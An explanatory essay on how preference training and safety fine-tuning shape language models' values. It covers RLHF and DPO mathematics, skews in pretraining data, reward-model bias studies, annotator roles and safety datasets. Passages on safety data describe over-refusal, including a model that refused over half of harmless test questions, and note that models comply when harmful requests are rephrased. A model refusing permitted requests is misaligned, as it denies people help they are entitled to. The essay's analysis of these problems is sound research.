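# Whether RLHF and safety training data capture human values, and where biased data leaves gaps

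## What the claim is and how preference training works

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers people. Developers give it example answers to imitate, including examples of how to handle harmful or sensitive requests, and train it on records of which answers a judge preferred. The best-known method for training on these preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers often describe the purpose as aligning the model with human values.

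Critics doubt that the method can do this. Their argument has many versions, but most come down to four steps:

1. A model learns from what its training data record.
2. Those data over-represent some people, topics and languages.
3. Developers collect judgments of answers with little context: who was asking, what for, and why the judge chose as they did.
4. So the trained model can miss some people's values, or misrepresent them.

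The conclusion is only that this can happen, which few people would deny. The disagreement is about how often it happens and how much it matters, and settling that requires examining how trained models behave as well as the data. The first premise is also complicated because models generalise from their examples instead of looking them up, so a gap in the data may or may not produce a gap in behaviour.

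Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot: "My mother has dementia and refuses her tablets. Can I crush them into her food without telling her?" The mother's health is at stake, as are honesty and whatever say she still has over her own body. Someone who means to drug a relative could send nearly the same message.

People who ask whether training "captures" the values in a case like this may mean any of three things. The data may *record* a value, as when an annotator (a person whom the developer pays or recruits to write, rate or compare answers) marks an answer down because it ignores the mother's wishes. The data may *represent* the people affected, if carers, people with dementia, and families with different ideas of what a daughter owes a parent all took part in the judging. And the model may *act* on the value in a situation no annotator saw, such as when a man asks about hiding his father's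 car keys. Any of these can easily happen without the others. For example, a careful outsider can mark down an answer that ignores the mother's interests even if nobody like her took part in the judging. Even a perfectly representative panel may never get a question in which her interests matter.

### One request through the pipeline

During pretraining, the model is trained on text such as nursing handbooks, forum posts by tired carers, court reports about poisonings, and novels. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model whose every training stage the Allen Institute for AI has published. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It might continue the daughter's question with a sound reply, a second complaint from another carer, or something worse. *Direct Preference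 Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why continuing text isn't enough. A developer wants the model to know about a misconception that half the population holds, but doesn't want the model to assert it half the time. The later training stages select from what the base model can do.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. One such answer might tell a carer that some tablets are dangerous when crushed, that a pharmacist may have a liquid version, and that hiding medicine raises questions of consent to discuss with a doctor. Some examples are safety instruction data, which pairs requests, many of them harmful or sensitive, with the answer or refusal the developer wants. If this data includes many refusals of requests to put drugs in people's food, the model may refuse the daughter as well. Refusing a harmless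 request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. An example does not by itself show which changes to the request would call for a different answer.

In the comparison stage, the tuned model generates two answers to the daughter, a and b. Answer a sends her to the pharmacist and asks whether her mother has said why she refuses. Answer b gives brisk instructions for crushing the medication. An annotator picks a. The preference data include the request, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the annotator's reason, which could have been respect for the mother, fear of a medical error or a liking for the warmer tone.

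A reward model turns such records into scores. It is a second model, often a copy of the tuned one with a new output layer, and it gives any answer a single number, r. To fit it, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a scores one point more than b, the formula gives a 73% chance that the annotator picks a. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

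The predicted choices depend only on the difference between the two scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these predictions, as long as the amount depends only on the request. So a comparison is recorded the same way whether the annotator picked the less bad of two terrible answers or the better of two good ones. It also doesn't record how strong the preference was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Annotators always value type A answers at 1. They value type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook the merit and count the answer as 0. B averages 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. An answer that warns the daughter of a rare and deadly drug interaction could easily be type B, since many annotators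 might overlook the warning's value.

Optimisation is the last step. Developers adjust the model, written π, to maximise

E[r] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref)

E[r] is the average score of the model's answers. The KL term measures how far those answers have moved from those of the starting model π_ref (normally the model after SFT), and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Casper and colleagues note that without this penalty, models often learn to output nonsense.

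In the exact solution to this objective, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to π_ref(answer) · e^(r/λ). The answer the daughter reads therefore depends on both the scores and the starting model's probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives b twice as often as a, and a scores one point higher. At λ = 0.5, the odds shift towards a by a factor of e², about 7.4, and a becomes almost four times as common as b. At λ = 2, the factor is only about 1.65, so b remains more common even though the annotators preferred a.

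Rafailov and colleagues turned that solution around. If the rewards fix the trained model's probabilities, then one can read the rewards off the probabilities: r equals λ log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the request and cancels in any comparison. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives

P(a over b) = σ(λ log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − λ log[π(b)/π_ref(b)])

Developers can therefore train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), is simpler and takes less compute. But it uses the same records and the same assumption about how people choose, so it cannot recover anything the comparisons left out.

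### An early catalogue of limits

In an early survey of RLHF's problems, Casper and colleagues sorted them by stage (the feedback, the reward model, the optimisation) and marked each as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could address it, or fundamental, meaning that a real solution would require another method. They considered it tractable to choose representative annotators and to deal with biases inherited from the pretrained model. Representing one person's values with a reward function is a fundamental problem in their classification, because those values shift with context and over time, as is representing a diverse society with a single reward function.

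By that classification, developers could largely repair the fault described in premise 2 of the critics' argument, while the one in premise 3 is more fundamental. The labels are judgments, though, and the paper calls the distinction between them soft. The distinction also depends partly on definition, because a repair that replaces RLHF with another method doesn't count as a repair within RLHF. Developers are free to change methods, and they have done so.

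### Why "RLHF" no longer names the whole process

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documents of six model families from five companies and describes a growing reliance on model-generated text. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons. In constitutional AI, it does this using principles written by people. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule-based checker. This works for a sum or a piece of code, but nobody has such a checker for the daughter's question.

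Olmo 3 is a useful example of how far the shift can go, because its makers released the data for every stage. It was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that followed the first two of those steps, used 2.1 million example answers and about 150,000 preference pairs. For Olmo 3's own preference stage, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 260,000 pairs: 125,000 from a rule that ranks one model's answers above another's, 125,000 judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 10,000 from longer conversations. A rule or a model therefore chose the preferred answer in the first 250,000 pairs. People influenced those choices indirectly, by selecting the rule and the judge and by writing much of the text the judge learned from.

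It is hard to say how typical this is of the large commercial models. Chalkidis found that recent documents disclose little about how human feedback was collected and often leave it unclear who set the objectives. "RLHF" has become a loose name for a pipeline that includes human comparisons among other things, and outsiders often can't tell how large a part those comparisons play. The critics' argument still applies, but the data now also include a model's predictions of which answer people would prefer.

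### Values and preferences

A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another. A value is a reason a person would stand by for judging conduct or outcomes good or bad. An annotator who picks the shorter answer at the end of a long shift has shown a preference, but may not have shown a value. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) observes that alignment researchers tend to treat preferences and values as the same, assuming that a machine that matches people's preferences also matches their values.

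*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against this at length on philosophical grounds. It starts from a standard model of choice in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β·U), where U is the option's expected utility and β, the "rationality parameter", is how strongly differences in utility affect choices. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with utilities as the scores.

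Such a model represents a person only as an ordering of options, but the concepts people reason with contain more than that. To judge whether an act was helpful, for instance, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act served that aim. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people evaluate options under several such concepts, weigh the results against each other where they can, and then decide. A comparison records only the decision. Two annotators may both choose answer a for the daughter, one out of respect for the mother's will and the other out of fear of an overdose. If the tablets were harmless vitamins, the two might well disagree, but their earlier recorded choices would not predict this.

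People sometimes can't weigh two options against each other. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may neither prefer one nor consider them equal, and scoring each option with a single number can't represent that.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves supply part of a decent reply. Language models seem to learn from text how people use words such as "honest", so a reward model, which starts from a base model, has some of this knowledge before it is trained on annotators' choices. Over many varied comparisons, respect for the patient may be the pattern that best fits those choices. Casper and colleagues also grant that RLHF has a practical merit, since people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, let alone define what makes it good. Preferences are therefore evidence about values, and sometimes good evidence. But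 when two values support the same choice, the comparison can't distinguish between them, and how the model treats the next case depends on tendencies it already had.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, checked whether researchers distinguish values from preferences. They began with four much-cited papers, including the 2017 paper that popularised learning from human comparisons and OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model tuned with RLHF. From 576 papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cite these, they selected 94, starting with the most cited and discarding those that mention value alignment only in passing. Two of five co-authors read each paper and answered thirteen questions, such as whether it defines value, whether it treats values as measurable, and whose values it refers to. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined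 nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no particular group of people as the holders of those values.

These figures call for some caution. Readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. (Kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers fall on one side, even if readers mostly agree.) Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen figures in their table average about 70%. Agreement was higher on the question about preferences, at 86% with a kappa of 0.47, so the 82% is the more reliable figure. It is also less surprising, since papers that cite the founding work on human feedback will naturally use preferences a lot.

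The count supports only the claim that this literature rarely defines what it would mean to capture values successfully. A missing definition doesn't make a model defective. A separate review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, similarly criticizes the phrase "value alignment" as imprecise. Some researchers were open about the limits of their method from the start. The InstructGPT paper, in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, says its method aligns the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the company's labelers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

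### Three roles for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, each of which calls for different people and a different test of whether their choices have done the job. In the extension role, annotators apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for. In the evidence role, they help the developer learn a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether people there would find something offensive. In the authority role, their choices count because they are a representative group with some right to settle the matter, like a small legislature.

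| Role | Who should judge answers to the daughter | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the developer's view | Agreement with labels the developer wrote |
| Evidence about facts | Pharmacists and dementia nurses | Accuracy, with agreement among judges as a good sign |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A match with the spread of opinion, disagreement included |
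| Authority | A random or representative group | Fair selection, and a developer who lets the result stand |

Whether a feature of a dataset is a flaw therefore depends on the annotators' role. A pool of annotators who share the developer's outlook is a failure if their role is authority, but it is what extension requires, and Coyne calls worries about diversity "misplaced" in that case. As far as it concerns annotators, Premise 2 of the critics' argument matters only if they are supposed to do something other than extend the developer's view. One can object that a company shouldn't decide alone what millions of people read about caring for their parents. That objection is serious, but it concerns the choice of role, and more varied data wouldn't resolve it while the company kept the final say.

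Real pipelines mix the roles. The InstructGPT team wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they marked down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This is extension, but they also asked candidates how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests they wanted knowledge they didn't have themselves. Anthropic's 2022 team let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this as evidence, but the team also kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases with the workers. The more worrying mixture is what Coyne calls misattribution, in which a developer advertises the judgment of experts or the public while keeping control, so the company seems less responsible for harm than it is.

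Coyne proposes splitting the work and giving each question its own pipeline: extension for tone, evidence for facts and for what a community finds offensive, and authority for political controversy. The daughter's request would have to be split too. Pharmacists can answer whether those tablets can go into food, but people who disagree about whether she may deceive her mother aren't making measurement errors. Most of the difficulty in a request like hers is weighing the separate results to reach one answer, and Coyne leaves open how a developer should do that.

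## Values a model carries over from its pretraining text

Before an annotator compares two answers to the daughter, the model has already trained on trillions of words that people wrote for other purposes. Many of those words are about what children owe their parents, when a lie is kind, and who decides for the sick. Which views appear most often depends on who writes online and which pages the developer keeps.

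### Who wrote the text

English was the language of 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, and Spanish was next at 6.0%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. English's share of training data is much higher. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, put it at about 93% for GPT-3 and about 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2.

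Those models are old, and few developers publish such figures, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates them indirectly. The researchers had several open-weight models (models that anyone can download) generate 100,000 stretches of text each, and used the mix of languages in the output to estimate the mix in the training data. English's share of the output was well above its share of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind many training corpora. The method assumes that a model's unguided output has a similar language mix to its training data, which is plausible but hard to check when the true figures are mostly secret.

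FineWeb-2, a public corpus of web text in languages other than English, shows how the rest divides. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model that used this corpus, lists the number of documents in each language:

| Language | Share of FineWeb-2 documents |
|---|---|
| Russian | 13.26% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 12.66% |
| German | 9.36% |
| Spanish | 8.88% |
| Dutch | 2.93% |
| Indonesian | 2.04% |
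| Standard Arabic | 1.26% |

FineWeb-2 has more documents in Dutch than in Indonesian, although Indonesia has more than ten times as many people as the Netherlands. All the non-English languages together make up only a small part of the data. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) counts 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb-2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb, combined. The *Apertus* figures imply that about 4.6 billion of these are in FineWeb-2, which leaves roughly 85% in English, though the two counts may come from different versions of the datasets.

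For many smaller languages, the kind of text is as much of a problem as the amount. *FineWeb2* (2025) counts 1,868 combinations of language and script in the corpus it introduces. In 1,320 of them, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. Those documents describe a daughter's duty to her mother in the words of the Ten Commandments and include very little from people who care for a parent.

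English pretraining text is itself skewed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. Nayeem and Rafiei tracked 1,813 pairs of American and British forms through six pretraining corpora and found that the American forms were more common in all six. In C4, American spellings made up about 75% of the total. Spelling reflects where a writer learned to write rather than what they value, and schools in countries such as India and Nigeria also teach British conventions.

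A document's country is harder to identify than its language. Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to assign a country to every document from its web address, but could do so for only 25.6% of them. Even among the labels they considered most reliable, only 41% matched the region declared on the page. An address ending in .com doesn't indicate a country, and a page about Egyptian cooking may be hosted on a French server. So nobody can say with much confidence how much of this text comes from Peru or Nigeria.

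None of these figures measures values directly. Someone in Lagos can write in English about Yoruba family obligations, and an American nursing textbook may discuss them too. The counts make it likely that the assumptions of American web writers are common in the data, but they don't show how those assumptions affect a model's behavior.

### Two routes into the finished model

Post-training could in principle remove these tendencies. One obstacle is the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Suppose the starting model gives an unconventional answer once for every thousand times it gives the conventional one, and 80% of annotators prefer the unconventional answer. At λ = 0.5, the exact solution from the previous section multiplies the ratio of unconventional to conventional answers by sixteen, so the conventional answer is still about sixty times as common. Annotators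 would have to prefer the unconventional answer in about 97% of comparisons for the two to become equally common. Developers can partly avoid this problem through SFT, where the example answers can make a rare answer common before the penalty applies.

Values from pretraining can also carry over through the reward model, which usually starts as a copy of a language model. Annotators' choices determine its scores only for the kinds of answers they compared. For other kinds, the scores depend on associations the network formed during pretraining. Removing the KL penalty would not solve this problem, because the model would still be trained to maximize biased scores.

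### "Love" and "Freedom"

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for the second effect in ten open-weight reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Six were built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. The idea came from an earlier study in which some of the same researchers had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

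To test whether this was more than an isolated example, the researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For the main test, they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to classify text. One sorts words into agency (pursuing one's own goals, as in "success" or "capability") and communion (relationships with others, as in "friends" or "love"). When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the scores reflect something like approval and not just a general tendency to favor certain words.

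The difference is moderate, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 0.40–0.43. If two bell-shaped groups differ by that much, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time. The difference is also relative, because both families favoured communion overall. When the researchers searched the whole vocabulary the families share, the ten best answers included on average five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

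The evidence from the second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, is weaker. When asked for the best thing in the world, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst, so it may just score those words higher in general.

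Christian and colleagues then looked for the split in the underlying language models by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion nouns. They found the same pattern in the instruction-tuned and purely pretrained versions, which is the best evidence that the difference predates post-training.

They also used the identity behind DPO, which lets one read a reward off the probabilities of a model before and after training. Nothing in the algebra requires the second model to descend from the first, so one can ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw answer is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, but this becomes enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, the score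 is

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Researchers checked the measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "duty", and the measure correctly identified those words. When applied to Gemma and Llama, it ranked "Freedom" first among 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew as the models got larger.

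### Training both on the same preferences

The ten public reward models differ in more than their base model. For example, three of the four built on Gemma have 27 billion parameters, while none built on Llama has more than 8 billion. So Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both.

In training on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps and then levelled off without closing. As the preference data pulled the models towards each other, the Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "decision". In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, the amount of data affected the gap, while its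 source made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap.

That isn't many by current standards. Olmo 3's preference stage used more than twice as many, though for DPO and not to fit a reward model. A well-funded developer could collect enough comparisons if the threshold held generally, but two other results suggest it may not. In an exploratory run with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, the reward model leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and its gap with the Llama-based model didn't narrow during training and remained even with the most data. Two public reward models that another team built on Gemma and Llama also still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

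The findings have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. One-word answers are very different from advice to a carer, although their earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer responses. The models in the training runs were small, and those runs tracked only agency and communion. The researchers didn't vary the pretraining text while holding the rest of the model fixed, so the study isolates the effect of choosing one company's base model over another's. Google and Meta haven't released the text. Both trained these models mainly on English, so the dominance of English alone can't explain why the models differ.

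The experiment also has no human benchmark, unlike surveys that compare finished models with populations, so neither "Love" nor "Freedom" can be called the more accurate answer. It shows that two developers can train two reward models on the same annotators' choices and get different scores for values those choices did not settle. This is more useful to the critics' argument than another count of languages, because it concerns what a trained model does.

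### Honesty and kindness after preference training

Christian and colleagues didn't train chatbots with their reward models. In a concurrent paper, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how chat models themselves trade off honesty and kindness. They borrowed a task from research on politeness, in which a speaker privately rates a cake someone else baked from one to five stars. The model then picks one of eight things the speaker might say to the baker, such as that the cake was "not amazing".

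The researchers then fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for people's choices in this task, in which the probability of a remark is proportional to

exp(α · [ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre])

U_inf is high when the listener could work out the true rating from the remark, and U_soc is high when the remark implies a rating the listener would be glad to hear. U_pre is high when the listener can tell from the remark that the speaker is balancing informing and pleasing them in a particular way. The three ω terms are the weights on these aims, and α is how consistently the speaker's choices follow them.

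Murthy and colleagues trained eight models, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets and two training methods (DPO and a standard form of reinforcement learning). One dataset, UltraFeedback, contains synthetic judgments, with an emphasis on instruction-following and truthfulness. The other is Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness.

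As one would guess, training on UltraFeedback led both starting models, Qwen and Llama, to put more weight on information, and training on Anthropic's data led them to put more on the listener's feelings. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. But Qwen gave information more weight than Llama did whichever dataset or method the researchers used, and the two models didn't converge.

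DPO has no reward model, and all the reinforcement learning runs shared a single one, so the lasting difference between Qwen and Llama must come from the starting models rather than from different reward models. One measure did converge under reinforcement learning, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The shared reward model may have pulled the runs together, but one measure on one task is weak evidence for that.

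The test uses multiple-choice questions about cakes and poems, and each model was trained on the preference data for only one pass. Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained the two starting models, so the "base model effect" includes the effects of that training too. Murthy and colleagues say only that the choice of base model and pretraining data "may" matter more than the choice of preference dataset or training method, and that level of caution seems about right.

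### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A model could have all of these leanings and still have learned what people care about, since the nursing handbooks and carers' forums in its training text explain at length why covert medication is troubling. If so, the gap that critics worry about is not in the model's knowledge of human values.

Matthew Barnett made a version of this case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a much-discussed post on the forum LessWrong. He was responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long argued that aligning advanced AI would be very hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known member, had illustrated one difficulty with a story about a genie. Someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and the genie hurls her out. The wish didn't specify that she should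 survive unhurt, or include countless other conditions that nobody would think to list.

Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, made this difficulty look smaller. It generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and it judged whether outcomes were good or bad about as sensibly as an ordinary person. He considered this more than passive understanding, because a system could understand human values but stay silent or lie about them. GPT-4 gave its judgments when asked, so developers could in principle use them as a workable "human value function". He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about maximising that function.

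Barnett reports that the MIRI side said he had picked the easy part of the problem. Nate Soares recalled people arguing that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and learn about human values, "but the hard bit is in making it care." Barnett replied that MIRI had once treated both parts as hard, and cited a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but stood by the substance. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, unlike the AIs in older thought experiments.

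Barnett's observation about GPT-4 seems correct, but it supports only a limited conclusion about pretraining. GPT-4 had also been through post-training, so its sensible answers can't all be credited to the pretraining text. Judging like "an average human" is a weaker achievement when people disagree, as they do about whether the daughter may deceive her mother. And a function that judges ordinary cases well may fail once training optimizes heavily for the score it gives.

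The distinction between knowing and acting still helps to interpret the experiments. Murthy and colleagues also tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, instructing them to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. The models' choices shifted sharply in the expected directions, and more than people's did under similar instructions. The models could evidently favour either goal, and their default was one of several possible weightings. Nayeem and Rafiei similarly found that asking for British English moved models towards British forms but didn't consistently remove the American default.

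One could test the daughter's case the same way, by asking the model what her mother might object to. It will probably mention consent and trust. If it then briskly tells a daughter who hasn't raised the matter how to crush the medication, the model contained the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it. More text about dementia care would do little to fix that failure. Post-training is the natural place to address it, since that is where developers influence which considerations the model brings up unasked.

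This reply is much weaker where there is little relevant text. GPT-4's common sense, as Barnett describes it, reflects values that people have written about extensively. If a family's language appears in the corpus mainly as scripture, or its customs appear mostly in outsiders' descriptions, a model may have learned too little about the family's values for any instruction to elicit them.

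## What example answers and safety instructions teach

SFT is the first stage at which a developer can show a model how to treat the daughter's question. For each request x and example answer y, training reduces

−log π(y | x)

which means making every word of the example more probable, given the request and the words before it. The formula contains no score and no worse answer for comparison, so nothing in it separates the important parts of an answer from the incidental ones. If an example apologises to a carer and then sends her to a pharmacist, the model learns the apology along with the advice.

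### What a safety example contains

Suppose a piece of safety instruction data has a user asking what to put in a flatmate's tea so that he sleeps through tomorrow. In the example answer, the assistant declines to help drug anyone, warns that sedatives can stop a person's breathing, and offers advice on the quarrel with the flatmate instead. The developer may add a harmless question that looks similar, such as how to get a cat to swallow a tablet, with a straightforward answer. The daughter's request resembles both examples, and neither shows the model which one to follow.

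Three open collections show where such material can come from. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built the *WildGuard* training set for a moderation model, which flags harmful requests and answers. The makers of Olmo 3 later used WildGuard data in SFT. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected the safety labels and comparisons in *BeaverTails* for research on moderation and RLHF. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023)Quickly made a much smaller set in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* specifically for SFT, when they knew of no open set for that purpose.

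| | Rao and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 86,759 items, 37,976 of them with an answer | 333,963 labelled entries, covering 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs | 2,000 requests with answers |
| Source of the requests | About 87% synthetic, 11% from earlier annotator-written sets, 2% from real users | 16,851 questions from earlier collections | Questions from an earlier collection, which GPT-3.5 reworded as instructions |
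| Source of the answers | Language models, told to refuse or to comply | Alpaca-7B, a small chat model | GPT-3.5 |
| Who judged them | GPT-4, with people checking a sample of 500 | More than 70 college-educated crowdworkers | The researchers |
| Outcome | Half of the answers are refusals | 44.6% of entries have the label "safe" | Most answers are refusals |

In the WildGuard data, each of 17,821 synthetic requests has one refusal and one answer that complies, because a moderation model has to recognise both. A developer who reuses the data for SFT has to keep only the refusals of harmful requests and the helpful answers to harmless ones. About 59% of the remaining examples would then be refusals.

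These collections share sources. All three draw on a set of conversations in which workers hired by Anthropic tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, and the WildGuard data also include material from the set that Bianchi and colleagues used. The requests therefore reflect, in part, what one group of workers thought would provoke harmful answers. They are also short. Those in the pool from which Ji and colleagues drew their questions average about 14 words, fewer than the daughter's two sentences, so they have little room to explain who is asking or why.

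Developers sort the requests by type of harm. Rao and colleagues used thirteen categories in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. BeaverTails has fourteen categories, ranging from terrorism and child abuse to "Controversial Topics, Politics". An annotator might put the daughter's question under drugs, under the catch-all "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior", or nowhere. These lists cover the ways an answer can do harm but leave out what a good answer should bring up, such as what her mother would say if asked.

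Human annotators and GPT-4 agree more on whether an answer is a refusal, the most mechanical question, than on whether it is harmful. On a test set of 1,725 answers, each judged by three annotators, Rao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for harm in the request and 0.50 for harm in the answer. GPT-4's labels on the training data matched the annotators' majority on 95% of items for refusal and 82% for harm in the answer.

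In BeaverTails, annotators judged each question and answer together, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer counted as safe, and refusal was not treated as the only safe response. The research team also decided in advance that annotators must always rank a harmless answer above a harmful one, and a quality-control department in regular contact with the team re-evaluated the crowdworkers' labels. In Coyne's terms, these annotators were mostly extending the researchers' judgment.

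### A few hundred refusals

Bianchi and colleagues tested how much safety data a model needs. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a synthetic dataset that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written examples, and trained three small models on each mixture. Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B, the main model in the study, gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand.

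The model became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples in its training data, and 500 to 1,000 reduced harmfulness substantially. Its general ability didn't drop on the standard benchmarks tested. But in an early measurement of over-refusal, the model trained on 2,000 safety examples reacted with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions.

The same experiments give two reasons to doubt that the models had learned a principle. First, even the model without safety data tended to reject a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it often complied when told to write an argument for the claim. Second, models trained on requests phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions.

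This 2023 work used small models, and the researchers tested direct requests, not attempts to get around the training. They measured harm mainly with automatic scorers, one of which they had trained on scores from the same Anthropic collection that supplied their safety examples. Still, the result explains why a small amount of safety data can matter so much. A few hundred similar refusals can change how a model responds to a whole class of requests. The experiment didn't attempt the harder task of teaching a model when to help a daughter with her mother's tablets.

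### Stances on immigration

Most example answers have nothing to do with safety. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these answers also change the positions a model takes by following four base models through post-training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion.

Their test has 550 questions, fifty on each of eleven topics, including immigration, abortion, the death penalty and family relationships. The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. The researchers kept questions that call for a judgment, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and removed factual ones, such as what the current immigration rate is.

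At regular points in training, the model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it, or is neutral. If p is that set of three probabilities, the model's value on a topic T is the average

v(T) = E[p(stance | question, answer, T)]

and the "drift magnitude" is the difference between v(T) at two points in training. A change of 0.10 in the neutral share means that roughly ten more answers in every hundred are neutral. The researchers also measured "drift time", the fraction of a training run that passes before a share comes close to its eventual peak or low point. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in about 93% of 25,000 cases.

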